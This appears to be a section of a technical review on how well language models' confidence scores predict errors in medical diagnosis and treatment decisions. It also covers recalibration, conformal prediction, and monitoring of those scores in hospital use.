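### Estimating the probability of disease

Gao and colleagues tested how well models estimate disease probabilities in hospital patients. They compared the models' token probabilities and stated percentages with predictions from XGBoost, a conventional classifier that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost learned from the measurements of some of these patients and made predictions for the rest.

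The AUROC for detecting disease averaged 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated probabilities, no better than chance. XGBoost did better on all three diseases. The table shows the ECE, and its headings show the share of patients who had each disease.

| Method | Sepsis (43%) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Token probability, Mistral 7B | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
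| Token probability, Llama 3 70B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stated probability, Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Stated probability, Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

Token probabilities appear better calibrated than XGBoost for sepsis only because they are nearly constant at about 0.33, which happens to be closer to the rate of sepsis than to the rates of the other two conditions.

The stated probabilities were also unstable. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description, Llama 3's ECE for heart failure dropped from 0.77 to 0.01. An ECE of 0.77 means the estimates were far above the true rate of 11%. Estimating 11% for every patient would give an ECE at least as low as the new one.

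XGBoost had an advantage because it was trained on patients from the same hospital, while the language models were given no examples. Gao and colleagues also trained XGBoost on the language models' internal numbers instead of the raw measurements, and for sepsis this worked almost as well. The internal numbers therefore contained useful information that the models' answers did not reflect. The patients were real, but the descriptions left out the history and doctors' notes that a clinician would read.

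Clinicians also estimate these probabilities badly. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, compared GPT-4 with 553 practitioners who had answered a survey in 2018 and 2019. The survey asked for the probability of disease before and after a test in five short cases. The researchers ran each case 100 times with GPT-4. The table shows some of the median estimates.

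| Case | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, positive test | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, positive test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Suspected urinary infection, positive test | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Statistical question, positive test | 2% | 95% | 2% |

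The clinicians gave positive tests far too much weight. If 1 person in 1,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, about 50 healthy people will test positive for every sick one, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Experience helped only slightly. The median estimate of breast cancer risk after a positive test was 60% among doctors in training and 50% among senior physicians.

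GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' for every estimate made before a test or after a negative result. After a positive result, its error was smaller in two cases, about the same in two and larger in one, the supposed urinary infection. The patient in that case had bacteria in the urine but no infection, which some clinicians identified and GPT-4 did not.

Comparing 100 runs of GPT-4 with 553 people favours the model because people's estimates vary more, which raises their average error even when their median is closer to the truth. Five simple cases also can't establish how well either would do with a clinic's ordinary patients, but they show that an overconfident model may still give better estimates than the clinician using it.

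### Deciding which drugs to stop

Socrates and colleagues used real records to test GPT-4o on decisions about stopping medications. The records covered 626 medications taken by 92 older emergency patients. For each medication, GPT-4o first checked whether any standard criterion for stopping it might apply, then whether the patient met that criterion. Medical students judged the same medications, and emergency physicians settled disagreements between the students and the model.

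The model did well at the first step, with an F1 of 0.86 against the students' judgements, but its F1 was only 0.58 at the second. Fewer than half of its recommendations to stop a drug matched the students'.

The researchers then plotted F1 against the share of decisions the model would pass to a person. With stated confidence, F1 stayed between 0.860 and 0.863 at the first step, however many decisions the model passed on, and ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 at the second step, the recommendations. They also tried a vote over five replies, weighted by stated confidence, and F1 ranged from 0.85 to 0.88 at the first step and from 0.62 to 0.73 at the second. Passing on uncertain decisions therefore helped somewhat with the recommendations and hardly at all with the first step.

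These curves measure F1 rather than error rate, so they don't show how many mistakes a reviewer would catch. GPT-4o recommended stopping only about 73 of the drugs, so a few decisions could noticeably change the result.

Socrates and colleagues conclude that the model was overconfident, partly because the lowest score from the weighted vote was 54.5%. That minimum is weak evidence, because the winner of a vote between two options always has at least half the total weight. Better evidence is that the scores were concentrated near the top of the scale even though many of the recommendations were wrong.

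Missing information and ambiguous context accounted for 39% of the errors. In one example, GPT-4o recommended stopping a diuretic because the patient had chronic kidney disease, which can disturb the salts in the blood. But the criterion for stopping it required an actual disturbance, and the model had no current blood results.

### Recognising that evidence is missing

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained models to notice when a hospital note lacks the evidence needed for a diagnosis. They created the models, called ConfiDx, by fine-tuning four open-weight models with 70 billion parameters on hospital notes and official diagnostic criteria. In half of the notes, they removed some of the evidence that the criteria require. The models had to name the disease, decide whether the note contained enough evidence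 for it, and explain both decisions.

Before this training, the best of the four models recognised about 6% of the incomplete notes. Afterwards, the four models recognised between 59% and 66%. They averaged 47% for diseases not in the training data and 50% for notes from another hospital.

Some of the initial failure occurred because the models had not identified which criteria to check. In a separate test on 20 published case reports, Zhou and colleagues gave every model the correct diagnosis and its criteria. The untrained models then averaged 40% accuracy at judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 45% and 65%, and the ConfiDx models did better than all of them.

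ConfiDx gives a yes-or-no warning rather than a confidence score, so researchers can't plot its calibration. The warning also doesn't directly predict errors. Experts checked that removing evidence from the notes had not changed the diagnosis, so a model could name the right disease and still correctly warn that the note did not establish it. Gaps researchers create on purpose may differ from those in ordinary notes.

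In a further test, expert clinicians diagnosed 200 cases, and ConfiDx was then given their diagnoses and produced its own. The experts were wrong on 28 of the 42 cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them, and on 10 of the 158 where it agreed. Rechecking the 42 disagreements would therefore cover 28 of the experts' 38 mistakes. In practice, seeing the model's output did not make the experts much more accurate at diagnosis, although they got 10.7% better at recognising insufficient evidence.

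Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence in words. The model in *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) labels each diagnosis as low, medium or high confidence. Wrong diagnoses labelled "high" made up 3.1% of its outputs, compared with 17.4% for a similar model with simpler training. Of the diagnoses labelled "high", 82.2% were correct. These figures imply that the model used the "high" label for only about one output in six, which may partly explain why it made few confident errors. The test was small, with 50 cases run five times each.

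### Confidence during a consultation

In a consultation, a useful confidence score should start low and rise as the patient supplies more information. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 ways of calculating confidence on 583 cases. The cases were synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD, and MedQA questions without their answer options. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis after seeing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information.

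The paper gives examples of how two of the usual confidence scores, average token probability and sample consistency, can fail. One model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity," which takes five tokens. It gave the first token a very low probability, but that token made the rest easy to predict, so the average was still 0.754. Sample consistency can fail when a patient reports only a fever. A model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training data, although a cold or pneumonia would fit just as well.

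Ren and colleagues therefore developed MedConf, which checks the evidence before asking for a score:

1. The model proposes a diagnosis.
2. A search program finds passages about that disease in medical texts, and the model lists the expected symptoms and how important each one is.
3. The model marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has reported.
4. It then states its confidence on the basis of this list.

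In the paper's example, the model might propose appendicitis for a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The diagnosis gets a score of only 30 out of 100 because the patient has not reported several decisive symptoms.

The table compares MedConf's AUROC for predicting errors with that of the best method of each ordinary kind, as selected by Ren and colleagues. They did not test token-based methods on GPT-4.1.

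| Cases and model | Stated confidence | Token-based | Consistency-based | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients, Llama 3.1 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.722 |
| Synthetic patients, GPT-4.1 | 0.682 | – | 0.622 | 0.795 |
| Dialogues, Llama 3.1 | 0.636 | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.687 |
| Dialogues, GPT-4.1 | 0.628 | – | 0.593 | 0.672 |
| MedQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.641 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.796 |
| MedQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.642 | – | 0.667 | 0.690 |

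Among the ordinary scores, stated confidence did best on the synthetic patients and the dialogues, and worst on the exam questions. MedConf did best in all six rows, but in five of them it led the next best method by only 0.02 to 0.05, a small margin for sets of about 200 cases.

The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.989 between stated confidence and accuracy. Each correlation compares averages at the six levels of information, so it shows that confidence rises as the model is given more information about the patients, not that confidence is lower for the patients the model gets wrong. For GPT-4.1 on the synthetic patients, the correlation was 0.989 but the AUROC was only 0.682.

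Ren and colleagues then ran simulated consultations in which a program questioned a virtual patient until the confidence score passed a threshold.

| Score | Average length, in utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Sample consistency | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probability passed the threshold before the program had collected enough information. But the result depends on the threshold as well as the score, and a higher threshold would have made those consultations longer. Comparing the scores on consultations of equal length would be fairer. MedConf's advantage over stated confidence is easier to interpret, because MedConf reached the same accuracy with fewer questions. Even so, nearly two thirds of the diagnoses were wrong.

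Repeating one or two exchanges in different words also changed stated confidence, even though it added no information. The scores for individual patients varied by an average of 48% of their mean, compared with 12% for MedConf.

### How the results compare with exams

On multiple-choice exams, token probability predicted errors clearly better than stated confidence did, but this advantage is less dependable when models write out a diagnosis. With Llama 3.1, a token-based score was the best ordinary method on MedQA without answer options but the worst on the dialogues. A written diagnosis spreads over several tokens and can take many forms, unlike an option letter.

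Sample consistency predicted errors well when models wrote answers to complete cases, and for Gemini 3 Pro on ultrasound quizzes, but not on the questions designed to mislead. Stated confidence was more useful when the amount of information varied, as in the consultations, but it hardly changed between skin photographs. Newer models may narrow some of these differences. In *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions*, Gu, Wyss and colleagues (2026) report that calibration has improved as models have developed, and that implicit confidence now matches or outperforms explicit confidence, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

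For written diagnoses, the best AUROC of any ordinary score was 0.79. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of cases and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.79, reviewing the least confident fifth of cases would catch about 44% of the errors. At 0.65, which is closer to most of the consultation results, it would catch about 31%, compared with 20% for a random fifth.

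### Evidence from live care

None of these studies followed a model's confidence scores and errors during live care. Gao, Socrates, Zhou and their colleagues used real patients' records, but only after the care had ended. The skin photographs also came from real patients, but the models' answers did not affect their treatment. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't capture the complexity of clinical practice, and plan trials in which clinicians use the scores.

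Old records may contain test results that the doctor did not have when making the decision, which can make the task easier than it was at the time. They also leave out whatever nobody wrote down, which can make it harder. They can't show what would have happened if the doctor had followed the model's advice. For the medications, the reference labels record what reviewers thought of stopping each drug, not whether patients did better without it.

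A study in live care would also have to record each score before the clinician acts and check a random sample of the confident answers. Otherwise, clinicians would find errors mainly among the low-scoring answers they review, and the score would seem to predict errors better than it does.

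## Correcting confidence scores and keeping them correct in use

A hospital can correct a model's overconfident scores without changing the model, through a process called recalibration. Someone first checks a sample of the model's outputs to find how often answers with each score are correct. A formula or lookup table then adjusts new scores to match those rates.

### Three ways to rescale a score

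Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw numbers by a single number, $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

If $T$ is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. The raw numbers 3, 1 and 0 gave a top probability of 0.844 in the earlier example, and with $T = 2$ they give 0.63. To find $T$, an engineer tries different values on the checked outputs and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. The method also works on the token probabilities of option letters, because their logarithms can take the place of the raw numbers. As Guo and colleagues point out, it never changes the model's answer, since the largest raw number stays the largest. (The temperature setting of a generative model does the same division, but there the result decides which tokens the model draws.)

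Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Here $z$ is the classifier's raw output. A stated confidence has no raw output, so the engineer uses the log odds of the score, and the regression is then the same as the one for the calibration slope. Changing $a$ spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and changing $b$ raises or lowers them all.

Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. It assumes only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises:

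1. Sort the checked outputs by score and calculate the share correct at each score.
2. Wherever a higher score has a lower accuracy than the one below it, merge the two groups and give both their joint accuracy.
3. Repeat until accuracy never falls from one group to the next.
4. Replace each new score with the accuracy of its group.

The table shows all three methods applied to the 1,000-answer example. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of each score by $T$, and the best-fitting $T$ here is 1.42.

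| | Original | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 answers, 90% correct | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 200 answers, 75% correct | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 answers, 60% correct | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 100 answers, 50% correct | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.1406 | 0.1405 |
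| AUROC for errors | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.716 |

Temperature scaling does worst here because it can only move scores towards 0.5, all by the same factor. No finite value of $T$ turns 0.60 into 0.50. Isotonic regression reaches an ECE of 0 because it replaces each score with the accuracy of its own group. The results in this table come from the same answers used to fit the corrections, so its ECE would be above 0 on new answers.

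Rescaling doesn't change the AUROC because it keeps the scores in the same order, so a reviewer who rechecks the lowest-scoring answers finds the same errors as before. It does allow a threshold calculated from costs to work as intended. Sharma and colleagues note that rescaling can't by itself recover errors that come from missing evidence or ambiguous wording.

Recalibration can slightly change how cases rank by confidence. Isotonic regression creates ties when it merges groups, so scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, the manual of a widely used software library, recommends Platt scaling to anyone who must keep the ranking. Temperature scaling can reorder cases when there are more than two options. For example, suppose a model gives the options for one question probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and those for another 0.53, 0.47, 0 and 0. With $T = 2$, the top scores become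 0.39 and 0.52, so the second question now ranks higher.

### How many checked cases a correction needs

The checked cases used to fit the correction must be new to the model. A classifier does better on the documents it trained on, so a correction fitted to those would leave its scores on new documents too close to 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling needs the fewest cases because it estimates only one number. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions as the example, the corrected value for a score of 0.95 will usually be between 0.86 and 0.91. With 100 answers, it could be from about 0.79 to 0.94. Sharma and colleagues got a good fit from about 134 case reports, but a hospital with so few should check the result on more cases before relying on a threshold.

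Isotonic regression estimates a separate value for each group of answers with the same score. If only 10 of 100 checked answers have a score of 0.60, between 2 and 8 of them may be correct by chance, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 before the group is merged with its neighbors. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) tested how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression need in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*. According to the scikit-learn documentation, which cites their paper, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling once there are roughly 1,000 cases.

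More flexible corrections can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling, which recombines the raw numbers of all the labels and so has more than 10,000 values to fit for 100 labels. On an image test with 100 categories, one network had an ECE of 16.5 percentage points before correction. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3 and isotonic regression to 5.0, but matrix scaling raised it to 25.5. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression were closer on text. For news articles in 20 categories, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 8.0 to 4.1 points and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.5. For film reviews with five grades, isotonic regression did better, with an ECE of 1.7 points against 2.6 for temperature scaling.

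Confidence scores for diagnosis codes are harder to correct. If a code applies to one hospital stay in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 checked stays will contain about one example, too few for any of these methods. According to the scikit-learn manual, Platt scaling may also work poorly for very unbalanced labels, because it works best when the raw scores for "yes" and "no" cases vary by the same amount.

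### Sets of answers with conformal prediction

A program can return a set of all plausible answers instead of correcting the score of a single answer. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that a fixed share of them, such as 90%, contain the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction.

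Suppose a hospital has 99 checked referral letters that the model has never seen.

1. For each letter, take the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result is large when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For each new letter, return every diagnosis with a probability of at least $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$.

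If the model gives a new letter scores of 0.84 for heart failure, 0.11 for pneumonia and 0.04 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the set contains only heart failure. For the breathless elderly woman, whose scores for the same three diagnoses are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the set contains heart failure and pneumonia.

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new letter comes from the same kind of patients as the other 99, its own result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct diagnosis. In general, with $n$ checked cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest result, and

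$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

(Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", which in selective prediction means the share of cases the model answers.)

This argument holds even for a poor model. If the probabilities were random noise, the sets would still meet the target, but they would have to include about 90% of the options. The size of the sets therefore indicates how informative the model's probabilities are.

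The 90% guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new cases resemble the checked ones and that their order carries no information. The guarantee is also an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the method still meets its 90% target. A guarantee for each individual patient is impossible in general. A hospital can reduce the problem by calculating a separate cut-off for each group it cares about, but each group then needs its own checked cases.

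The result also depends on which cases the hospital happened to check. With 1,000 cases, the long-run rate for a 90% target typically lies between 88% and 92%, so Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 for most purposes. With 100 cases, the rate could be as low as 84%.

### A test in English and Arabic

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026) tested temperature scaling, conformal prediction and selective prediction on the same answers. The answers came from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B (a version of Llama 2 with further training in Arabic). The questions were 2,816 English ones from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions from MedAraBench. The confidence score was the token probability of the chosen option letter, rescaled so that the options' probabilities added up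 to 1.

| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| ECE before scaling | 0.386 | 0.486 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Best-fitting $T$ | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| Share of options in a 90% set | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
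| Error rate, all questions | 43.9% | 57.0% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| Error rate, most confident fifth | 9.8% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |

Adjusting the scores with a single number, $T$, removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. Qwen's $T$ was large because its scores were so extreme. It gave scores above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, and only about two thirds of those answers were correct.

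After scaling, Jais had a low ECE because 98% of its test answers in Arabic had scores near 0.27 or 0.33, close to its accuracy of 0.31. These scores are almost as flat as those in the referral-letter example, so they do little to help anyone find errors.

Scaling also left some useful scores too low. In one random split of the English questions, Qwen's 169 most confident answers had an average scaled score of 0.83, but 92% of them were correct. No scaled score reached 0.90, so a clinic that required a score of at least 0.90 would have accepted no answers, even though more than a tenth of them were, as a group, at least 90% correct. A more flexible correction, such as isotonic regression, might have fixed this.

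Every conformal test came within 0.6 percentage points of its target, but the answer sets were often too large to be useful. Qwen's sets included every option for a quarter of the English questions, and Jais's sets did so for two thirds of the Arabic questions. Sets chosen at random would need to include 90% of the options to meet the same target, and Jais's Arabic sets were hardly smaller than that.

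The guarantee doesn't apply separately to sets with a single answer, which look the most useful. In English, 23% of Qwen's sets had one answer, which was right 86.7% of the time. In Arabic, single answers were right 78.1% of the time. Results also varied by subject. Qwen's sets contained the right answer for 81% of 74 English microbiology questions and 78% of 128 Arabic surgery questions. Chance could explain much of the microbiology shortfall, since that was the lowest result among many English subjects, but it is less likely to explain the surgery shortfall.

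Selective prediction worked well only for Qwen in English, where the error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when the model answered only the fifth of the questions it was most confident about. The other four fifths would go to a person, and Qwen's answers to those were wrong slightly more than half the time.

The study doesn't show that Arabic itself makes calibration harder, because the two sets of questions differ in subject, level and number of options. Jais often answered with an Arabic letter, so the main analysis added the token probabilities of the Arabic and Latin versions of each letter. Mariya found that counting only the Latin letters changed the chosen option on 35% of the Arabic questions but barely affected accuracy, ECE or AUROC.

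Testoni and Calixto found that a conformal method could also miss its target. They used 20 sampled answers per question to build sets of answer options, aiming for 90% of the sets to contain the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with an average of 1.18 options per set, and OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% with 1.40. Llama 3.1 70B reached 85.5% with 1.08 and fell short in every specialty and question type. They attributed this to overconfidence and to a cut-off that was set on the calibration questions and did not transfer to the test questions.

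### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Developers can also train the model itself to produce better confidence scores. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for clinical decision agents that works like a bet. Higher stated confidence increases both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. As with the proper scores described earlier, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Training requires only a record of which answers were correct, so nobody has to write examples of ideal confidence scores.

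A model can learn only from the confidence scores it tries. If it writes 95 in nearly every reply, it will almost never try 40 and learn that 40 would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of the approach and proposes first fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole confidence scale evenly. Medical models will probably need this step, because many rarely state a confidence below 80.

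In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence that matches their sample consistency. A model that would give the same answer in 7 of 10 samples should state a confidence of about 70, whether or not the answer is right. In training, the model gave each sentence a confidence score and also predicted how well its scores matched its consistency. Replies with well-matched scores received extra weight when that prediction was also accurate.

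After the models were trained on 2,000 general-knowledge questions, the match between stated confidence and consistency rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. These scores are averages over ten sets of questions, and 1 is a perfect match. Without the extra weighting, the scores were 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

A score that matches consistency can still be a poor guide to errors. After training, Llama's sample consistency had a Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.24 that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy of 41% would get. Models sometimes give the same wrong answer in every sample, as they did on the medical questions designed to mislead them, and this training would teach them to state a confidence of 100 in those cases. The main results include no separate figure for medicine.

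Some researchers have begun to apply such training to medical images. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that earlier medical work on stated confidence changed the prompt rather than the model. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) presents ConRad, which trains models to attach a score to a whole radiology report or to each sentence. The whole-report score can be trained to predict how similar the report is to a reference report. In that case, a score of 0.8 means an expected similarity of 0.8, not an 80% chance that the report is free of errors. A report that names the wrong lung could still be very similar to the reference, so the sentence scores are probably more useful for finding mistakes.

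Calibration training did not enable Jev to identify the unanswerable questions in MetaMedQA. ConfiDx, however, was trained on notes with evidence deliberately removed and became much better at detecting missing evidence. Training examples may therefore need to include the kind of uncertainty that a clinic wants the model to report.

A hospital that can't train a model can give it feedback in the prompt. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions and state their confidence, then gave them points under a strictly proper scoring rule. They added a summary of each model's tendency to be over- or underconfident to the prompt for new questions. This cut the average ECE by 58% across four models and three benchmarks, but ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

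### New hospitals and new model versions

Every correction described here assumes that future cases resemble the checked ones. This assumption can fail even when the model stays the same. Suppose 30% of breathless patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 10% at another. If the disease looks the same at both, a patient with a calibrated pneumonia probability of 0.50 at the first hospital would have a probability of only 0.21 at the second. The second hospital can correct this by lowering $b$ in Platt scaling by 1.35, which it can calculate from the two rates alone. If its doctors also write their notes differently or see different diseases, it needs its own checked cases.

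Small differences in wording can matter too. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Li and Huai (2025) used a conformal method to select the set of words in a medical question that explain the answer. When they added noise to the test questions, these sets often missed more of the important words than the target allowed. A more cautious version that allowed for synonyms stayed within the target, with slightly larger sets. The experiment tested explanations rather than diagnoses, but conformal methods rely on the same assumption for both.

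A correction fitted to one model version may no longer work for the next. In the Arabic and English study, the best $T$ ranged from 3.4 to 10.9 across two models of similar size. On a two-option question, a raw score of 0.999 becomes 0.69 with Qwen's English $T$ of 8.7 but 0.88 with Jais's English $T$ of 3.4. Changing the prompt, reasoning setting or numerical precision can have a similar effect, as happened with the compressed version of Mistral-7B.

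A hospital can separate changes in the model from changes in its patients by keeping two sets of checked cases. The first is a fixed set that it runs through every new version before switching, so any change in the scores or their accuracy comes from the model. The second is a random sample of recent outputs, including confident ones, which shows whether the correction to the scores still fits current patients.

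| What to record | Who must check answers | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores and size of answer sets | Nobody | Different patients, or an unannounced change to the model |
| Share of replies without a usable score | Nobody | A changed reply format |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | A reviewer, on a random sample | The correction no longer fits |
| Share of answer sets that contain the right answer | A reviewer, on a random sample | The conformal cut-off no longer fits |
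| AUROC for errors | A reviewer, on a random sample | The scores have become better or worse at finding errors |

The first two rows give the earliest warning, but they can miss a serious problem. A model may keep giving scores of 0.95 on cases of an unfamiliar disease, so the distribution of scores looks normal while the error rate rises.

The size of the random sample limits how small a rise in errors a hospital can detect. Suppose 10% of the accepted answers are expected to be wrong, and reviewers check a random 100 of them each month. If the hospital investigates whenever they find 17 or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once in 50 months and catch a doubling of the error rate within a month about 80% of the time. It would detect a rise from 10% to 13% in only about one month in seven. Catching that rise 80% of the time would take about 1,000 checks, so the hospital should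 also add up its results over several months.

Refitting makes sense before a new model version, prompt or site goes live, after a change in coding rules or in the kinds of patients referred, and whenever the random sample shows a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. With few new cases, refitting only $b$ or $T$ is safer than fitting a new isotonic regression. Each refit needs fresh cases for testing. If the AUROC has fallen, refitting alone won't restore the score's ability to find errors, and the hospital may have to send more cases for human review or stop using the score.

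### How readers respond to confidence

Even a correct score helps only if the reader interprets it correctly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared three language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was worse than the models' own scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers worded each explanation to match the model's confidence, this gap and the gap in calibration narrowed for all three models, though people's judgements generally remained less well calibrated than the models' scores.

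The choice of words has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

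All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the drop for "I'm not sure" is far too large to be chance, and the study found that this was also the most common expression of doubt in chat models' replies. If a model used that phrase for answers with a 60% chance of being correct, most readers would disregard answers that are more likely to be right than wrong. People relied on a plain "I would answer", which expresses no particular confidence, more often than on "I'm pretty sure".

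Liu and colleagues used a second language model to turn numerical confidence scores into phrases suited to the reader and the subject. Human judges found the results more natural and helpful than those of an earlier method in at least 95% of comparisons. The judges were rating style, so this doesn't show whether readers then relied on the right answers.

Neither reliance study tested clinicians making decisions about patients. Doctors may read "probable pneumonia" differently from the public, and they can compare the answer with the patient in front of them. In the earlier experiment, clinicians missed more needed treatments when the AI deferred to them, which is a reason for caution even though the experiment didn't test confidence scores. A hospital could test its own display by showing clinicians past cases with and without the score and counting how often they accept wrong answers and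 reject right ones.
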